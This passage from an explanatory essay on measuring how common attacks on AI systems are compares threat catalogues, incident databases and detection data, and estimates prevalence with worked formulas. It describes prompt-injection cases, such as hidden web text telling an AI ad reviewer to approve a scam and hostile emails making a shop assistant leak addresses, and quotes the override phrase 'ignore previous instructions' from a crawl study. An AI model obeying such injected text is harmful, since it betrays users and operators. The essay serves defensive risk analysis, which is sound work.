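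There is also a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Its proof has two cases. In one of them, the statement about program length is false, so a checker that fails to verify that statement has not missed a true one.

The practical conclusion is probably right anyway, because other evidence supports it. Attackers who adapt have beaten many published defences, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite separate theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, a long enough prompt can draw it out. Neither result shows how often such prompts occur in real use. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find them. It also doesn't help defenders estimate how long the search would take.

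NIST recommends that developers keep red teams searching for new attacks, update safeguards when they find one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The shop's restricted lookup already limits the damage from one kind of attack. Its next exercise could start with the made-up address already in a stranger's inbox, and measure how long the staff take to notice, switch off the lookup and find out which other drafts went out.

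## How the frameworks compare as evidence of how common a threat is

No AI framework or incident collection in the table below measures field prevalence, the share of exposed systems or interactions in which a threat occurs. Several contain counts, which readers can easily mistake for frequencies if they don't check what each count covers.

| Source | One record | Who supplies it | Grading of evidence | What somebody counts | Denominator | Use to a red team |
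|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique with linked case studies | MITRE, security companies, outside contributors | Feasible, demonstrated or realized | Nothing | None | Attack steps to adapt |
| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack | NIST's authors, mostly from research papers | None | Nothing | None | Exact terms for what an attacker wants, controls and knows |
| OWASP language-model list | A category of risk | Practitioners who vote, and public databases | None | Votes and incident records | The 6,639 records OWASP could sort | A check that no category goes untested |
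| AI Incident Database | An event with alleged harm or near harm | Editors and the public | Entry rules, but no grades | Incidents | All incidents in the database | Failures that have affected real people |
| AVID | A flaw | Outside contributors | A report for some flaws | Flaws | None | A few ready-made test inputs |
| Anthropic's study | A banned account | Anthropic, from its own logs | None, but a risk score | Accounts that used each technique | 832 accounts | Steps that attackers hand to a model |
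| Google DeepMind's misuse records | A request for help with an attack | Google | None | Requests, as a single total | None | Expensive attack phases to test first |

Every denominator in the table is the number of items in someone's collection, not the number of exposed systems. Only ATLAS grades its evidence on a scale, and one confirmed attack is enough for the top grade.

The sources most useful for writing tests tend to provide the fewest counts. ATLAS, for example, describes steps that a tester can copy but gives no totals. The AI Incident Database does give totals, but it includes few such steps. Counts from different sources can't be added together because their units differ. One campaign against an assistant could be a single case study in ATLAS, one incident in the database and 50 requests in a developer's logs.

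### Biases that affect all of them

Most of these sources draw on public reports of attacks, either directly or through experts who have read them. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, a call for better data on ordinary attacks, warns that such reports "might give deceiving answers" about how common a technique is.

One reason is that analysts write up new techniques and ignore the ordinary ones that attackers use repeatedly. This bias may be stronger for AI, because a researcher can publish the first email that hijacks an assistant but not the hundredth, which would also add no new technique to ATLAS. An attack could therefore become more common while new reports of it stop.

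Security vendors write many of the reports. Each vendor sees only what its own products and customers expose to it, and each has something to sell. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports that real attacks now use hidden instructions in web pages, and it recommends four of the company's products. Its main example is a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. The report says Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real ad-checking system, but a reader who remembers only the headline would mistake the attempt for a success.

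MITRE also notes that some kinds of victim are more likely than others to report an attack or have one reported. A public body that exposes citizens' records may have to announce it, while a shop whose AI assistant wrongly paid one refund can write off the loss and tell nobody. Some victims, such as the targets of membership inference, may never learn of the attack.

MITRE suspects that authors report the techniques that come to mind most easily, and the same effect probably influences OWASP's voters.

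ATT&CK shares these biases, though it has far more data behind it. *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, by the security research firm Cyentia, compared 22 major industry sources and found that 36% of the techniques appeared in none of them. Some of those techniques may be rare, and others may be hard to see. The sources also differed widely in how often they reported techniques, and Cyentia attributes many of these differences to data that isn't comparable.

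Agreement between frameworks is weak evidence that a threat is common. Attacks on AI agents, for example, appear in ATLAS, OWASP's lists and vendors' reports. These attacks may be common, or all three sources may be based on the same new and interesting cases.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Analysts can apply the same method, capture-recapture, to lists of incidents.

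Suppose one list has 40 attacks on AI systems from a given year, another has 30, and 10 attacks appear on both. The second list has found 10 of the first list's 40, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all attacks, its 30 entries imply 120 attacks in all. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared entries. The two lists contain 60 different attacks between them, so another 60 would be on neither.

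The formula assumes that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other attack to be on the second. Famous attacks break this assumption. Suppose 8 of the 10 shared attacks were so widely reported that both lists were bound to include them. Without those 8, the lists have 32 and 22 entries and share 2, which suggests 32 × 22 ÷ 2 = 352 lesser-known attacks. Adding the famous 8 gives 360, three times the first estimate. The new estimate is also fragile, since it would fall to about 243 if the lists shared one more lesser-known attack.

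If two lists copy from each other, an estimate of total incidents based on their overlap will be too low. The AI catalogues do copy. NIST, for example, took its VirusTotal case from ATLAS. Specialisation also distorts the estimate. If one list covers banks and the other covers hospitals, they will share few incidents and the estimate will be too high.

ATLAS and the AI Incident Database are the obvious pair of lists to use for estimating how common attacks are, but they would need a lot of preparation. Many ATLAS cases are exercises, which the database's editors normally leave out, so an analyst would first have to pick out the real attacks in both lists and match them by hand. The estimate would still miss attacks that nobody noticed, because neither list could have included them.

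### How ordinary cybersecurity counts attacks

MITRE has tried to measure how often attackers use each ATT&CK technique by collecting detections instead of reports. Its Sightings Ecosystem gathers data from companies on sightings, which are events where a security tool or analyst detected a technique in use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* to the project lists Fortinet, Verizon Business, HCA Healthcare and JPMorgan Chase among the partners.

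The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Key Results* page reports over 1.6 million sightings from August 2021 to September 2023. They include 173 of the 201 main techniques in ATT&CK at the time, but the 15 most frequent account for 82% of all sightings, so a company that can't defend against everything could reasonably start with those. The most frequent was Command and Scripting Interpreter, in which an attacker runs commands through a tool such as PowerShell.

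The ranking isn't very stable. Seven techniques from the previous edition dropped out of the top 15 in this one, including the previous first, Scheduled Task/Job, in which an attacker makes a computer run a program at set times. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that such shifts may reflect what defenders have learned to detect rather than what attackers do. Software labelled most of the events, and no human checked them. Human analysts can also disagree. If an attacker uses a stolen account to run a program through PowerShell, one analyst may record the PowerShell and another the stolen account.

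Sightings also can't show how common a threat is in the field, because the results don't include the number of machines the contributors monitored in each sector. Manufacturing had twice as many sightings as any other sector. Manufacturers may face more attacks, or the contributors may simply monitor more machines for them.

How data is collected affects how many techniques a study finds. Anthropic found 482 sub-techniques among only 832 accounts, while the 1.6 million sightings include 353 techniques and sub-techniques. A developer's logs contain requests for attacks that never took place, whereas a security tool records only what it recognises on a machine. ATT&CK also changed between the two studies, but that is probably not the main reason for the difference.

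CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since November 2021. It had passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025. A software flaw qualifies if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. US civilian agencies must then fix it by a deadline. Like the "realized" label in ATLAS, the catalogue doesn't count attacks, so a flaw that attackers exploited once looks the same as one they exploit every day.

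The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes new scores daily. The statistical model is trained on exploitation attempts that security companies have detected and on features of each flaw, such as whether working attack code is public. FIRST cites research that found signs of exploitation for only about 2% to 7% of published flaws, so a company that can identify those flaws has much less patching to do.

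An EPSS score estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within a month anywhere the contributing companies can see it, not the chance that they will attack a particular organisation. People can check these forecasts against later attacks, which they can't do with an ATLAS label or an OWASP rank. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 0.02, the model predicts that attackers will exploit about 20 of them within the month. If they exploit 100, the model needs fixing.

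### What AI versions would need

A catalogue of known exploited flaws in AI products would be the easiest of the three to start, because CVE already supplies identifiers for the software around models. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to catalogue, since many have no identifier and no patch that reliably removes them. The ATLAS label provides some of this information, but only for techniques. A team can do more if it knows that attackers have exploited a particular version of a product it runs than if it knows only that they have used prompt injection.

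MITRE's Sightings pilot has already produced a record format that an AI version could use. Each record must give the start and end times, the technique, and whether a human confirmed the detection. The victim's sector, country and size are optional. If the shop's email filter caught a hidden instruction, the shop could fill in such a record in a minute, but an analyst would also want to know the model version, which tools the assistant had, and whether the assistant followed the instruction. MITRE's format also has no field for how much material the contributor monitored, so the shop would have to add the number of emails its filter checked. Otherwise, the record would again lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

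The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Lessons Learned* page reports that some contributors used technique numbers from before ATT&CK's 2020 reorganisation, which staff spent a lot of time converting. Others filled required fields with "unknown", so analyses of sectors and privilege levels tended to cover only a third of the data. ATLAS has monthly releases, so a similar AI project would need to choose one version at the start.

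An AI version of EPSS would depend on both of the other projects. It would need a stable list of flaws to score and a steady supply of detections for training and for checking its forecasts. A developer that replaces its AI model every few months could make much of the old data useless.

Honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract attackers, could supply some of the missing detections. If researchers put 200 fake shop assistants online for a month and 30 of them received at least one injection attempt, the prevalence among the decoys would be 15% per month. Real shops might attract more or fewer attackers than decoys, but the researchers would know how many systems the percentage was based on.

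MITRE's plans are a partial step towards measuring how common attacks are. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, writes that the Center will collect real-world observations for ATLAS and work out which data sources reveal attacks on AI systems. It makes sense to start there, because defenders have to be able to detect attacks before they can count them. But the Center will use the observations to update the catalogue, and those updates could add techniques without showing how often any of them occurs.

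Sundar also announces a new method for ranking ATT&CK techniques, which combines how much defenders can do about a technique with how often it appears in public vendor reports. In its own call for sightings, MITRE warned against using this kind of report as raw data on prevalence. Adding up the reports will show which techniques vendors often mention, and users should read the ranking that way.

### Prompt injection on the open web

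The best denominators so far come from public web pages, which researchers can search without permission. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were other kinds of text, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

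The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, a prevalence of about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts. Dividing the paper's headline total of 15,387 by 1.2 billion pages would be misleading, because that total includes 3,312 injections from two other search services, which the researchers queried only for matches.

Few of the injections were attempts to steal, and only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions. Site operators themselves had placed about 81% of the injections found in the crawl. Many seem designed to disrupt web scrapers, for instance by telling a model to return random numbers. People could disagree about whether the rest count as attacks, since a site owner who doesn't want a company to copy her pages might reasonably call them self-defence.

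Khodayari and colleagues describe their prevalence figure as a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses disguised wording and text in most other languages. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the crawler. However, the researchers accepted every match in the HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, without checking each one. Those matches make up about 45% of the injections in the crawl, and many assistants probably never pass the headers to the model.

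A crawl also measures how many pages contain an injection at one moment, not how often people add them. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

To test whether the injections work, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and small models reading plain text did so 8% of the time. If assistants read pages at random, the 1.6% rate and the share of pages containing injections would together imply about one followed injection per eight million pages. This estimate is very rough, because the test weighted rare and common wordings equally and assistants don't read pages at random. The 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates of injection, so an assistant that mostly reads those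 would encounter fewer.

Google searched Common Crawl too and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication, but expects both the scale and the sophistication to grow. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger snapshot could account for some or all of the rise unless Google corrected for it.

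Unit 42's warning and Google's calmer description are compatible. Unit 42 shows that some attackers have serious aims, while Google's search of Common Crawl suggests that most injections on the public web are crude. Neither helps much in judging the threat to the shop's assistant, which reads emails. Common Crawl doesn't include private inboxes, and we don't know how common injections are in customers' emails.

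### Whether teams need frequencies to set priorities

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues that ATLAS, OWASP's list and the AI Incident Database each give only a partial view of the threats. It also argues that AI has no established way to combine likelihood and impact into one score, so organisations know about many risks but can't rank them. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* suggests that a team planning its tests ask which threats are most prevalent in its industry, but none of the sources in the comparison table can answer that question.

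The opposing view is that frequency data isn't worth waiting for, because attackers adapt, the rarest attacks can be the worst, and past counts mislead in a field this new. Microsoft's advice to rank threats by severity, and to use frequency only to choose the response, is close to this view.

Attackers change their procedures faster than their techniques. Cisco doesn't list procedures in its framework because they are too numerous and change too quickly, and a count of last year's hostile emails by exact wording would soon be worthless. The second most common technique in the first edition of Sightings became the most common in the next, although much of the list below it changed. On the web, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and most of the affected pages had contained injections for months. Those site owners face little pressure to change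 their wording, however, so this is weak evidence of how quickly determined criminals adapt.

A rare attack can do the most damage, so severity should be measured as well as frequency. Most risk formulas already multiply the two. The more serious problem is that rare attacks are hard to measure. Suppose the shop checks 10,000 old emails and finds no hostile instructions. At a true prevalence of p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The shop can be fairly confident only that the prevalence is below 0.03%. If it receives 100,000 emails a year, that still allows up to 30 hostile ones.

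If threats in this new field are changing fast, that is a better argument for measuring them often than for not measuring them. A rise of 32% in three months would triple the number of malicious injections in a year if that rate continued. Two scans are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a count from last year could be badly out of date. FIRST deals with a similar problem by publishing new EPSS scores every day.

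In *CORTEX*, Muhammad and colleagues base their framework on more than 1,200 incidents, sort failures into 29 groups, and use simulation to show how uncertain the final scores are. But neither a collection of incidents nor a simulation can establish how many systems were exposed, and a likelihood score can easily hide that missing data. A team that reads the score as the rate of failure in deployed systems would be worse off than one that admitted it didn't know the rate.

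Often a team doesn't need to know the frequency precisely. Suppose a leaked address costs the shop £50,000 on average, and restricting the order lookup costs £2,000 a year and stops the leaks completely. The fix pays for itself if it prevents more than

£2,000 ÷ £50,000 = 0.04 leaks a year,

or one every 25 years. If 6% of hostile emails succeed, as in the shop's test, that is about two hostile emails every three years. The shop can make this decision without any field data, since it would be surprising if it received fewer.

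The frequency of a threat matters when the response is expensive. If the shop instead hired somebody for £40,000 a year to read every incoming email first, it would break even by preventing 0.8 leaks a year, which corresponds to about 13 hostile emails. With the 2% to 16% range from the same test, the break-even point could be anywhere from 5 to 40. The shop would be guessing whether it receives enough hostile emails to justify the hire, because the 10,000 clean emails are still consistent with up to 30 hostile ones a year.

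The critics are therefore right about costly defences, but their argument is much weaker for deciding what to test. A red-team exercise on one technique usually costs little compared with the damage it might prevent, so a team can draw up a first list from reachability and severity alone. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* page describes MITRE's own ranking method for ATT&CK, which already uses prevalence alongside choke points in an attack and what defenders can do about each technique. Before the shop starts using its email reader, it could search more of its own inbox. It would need to find no hostile instructions in about 22,500 emails to be fairly confident that it receives fewer than 13 a year.
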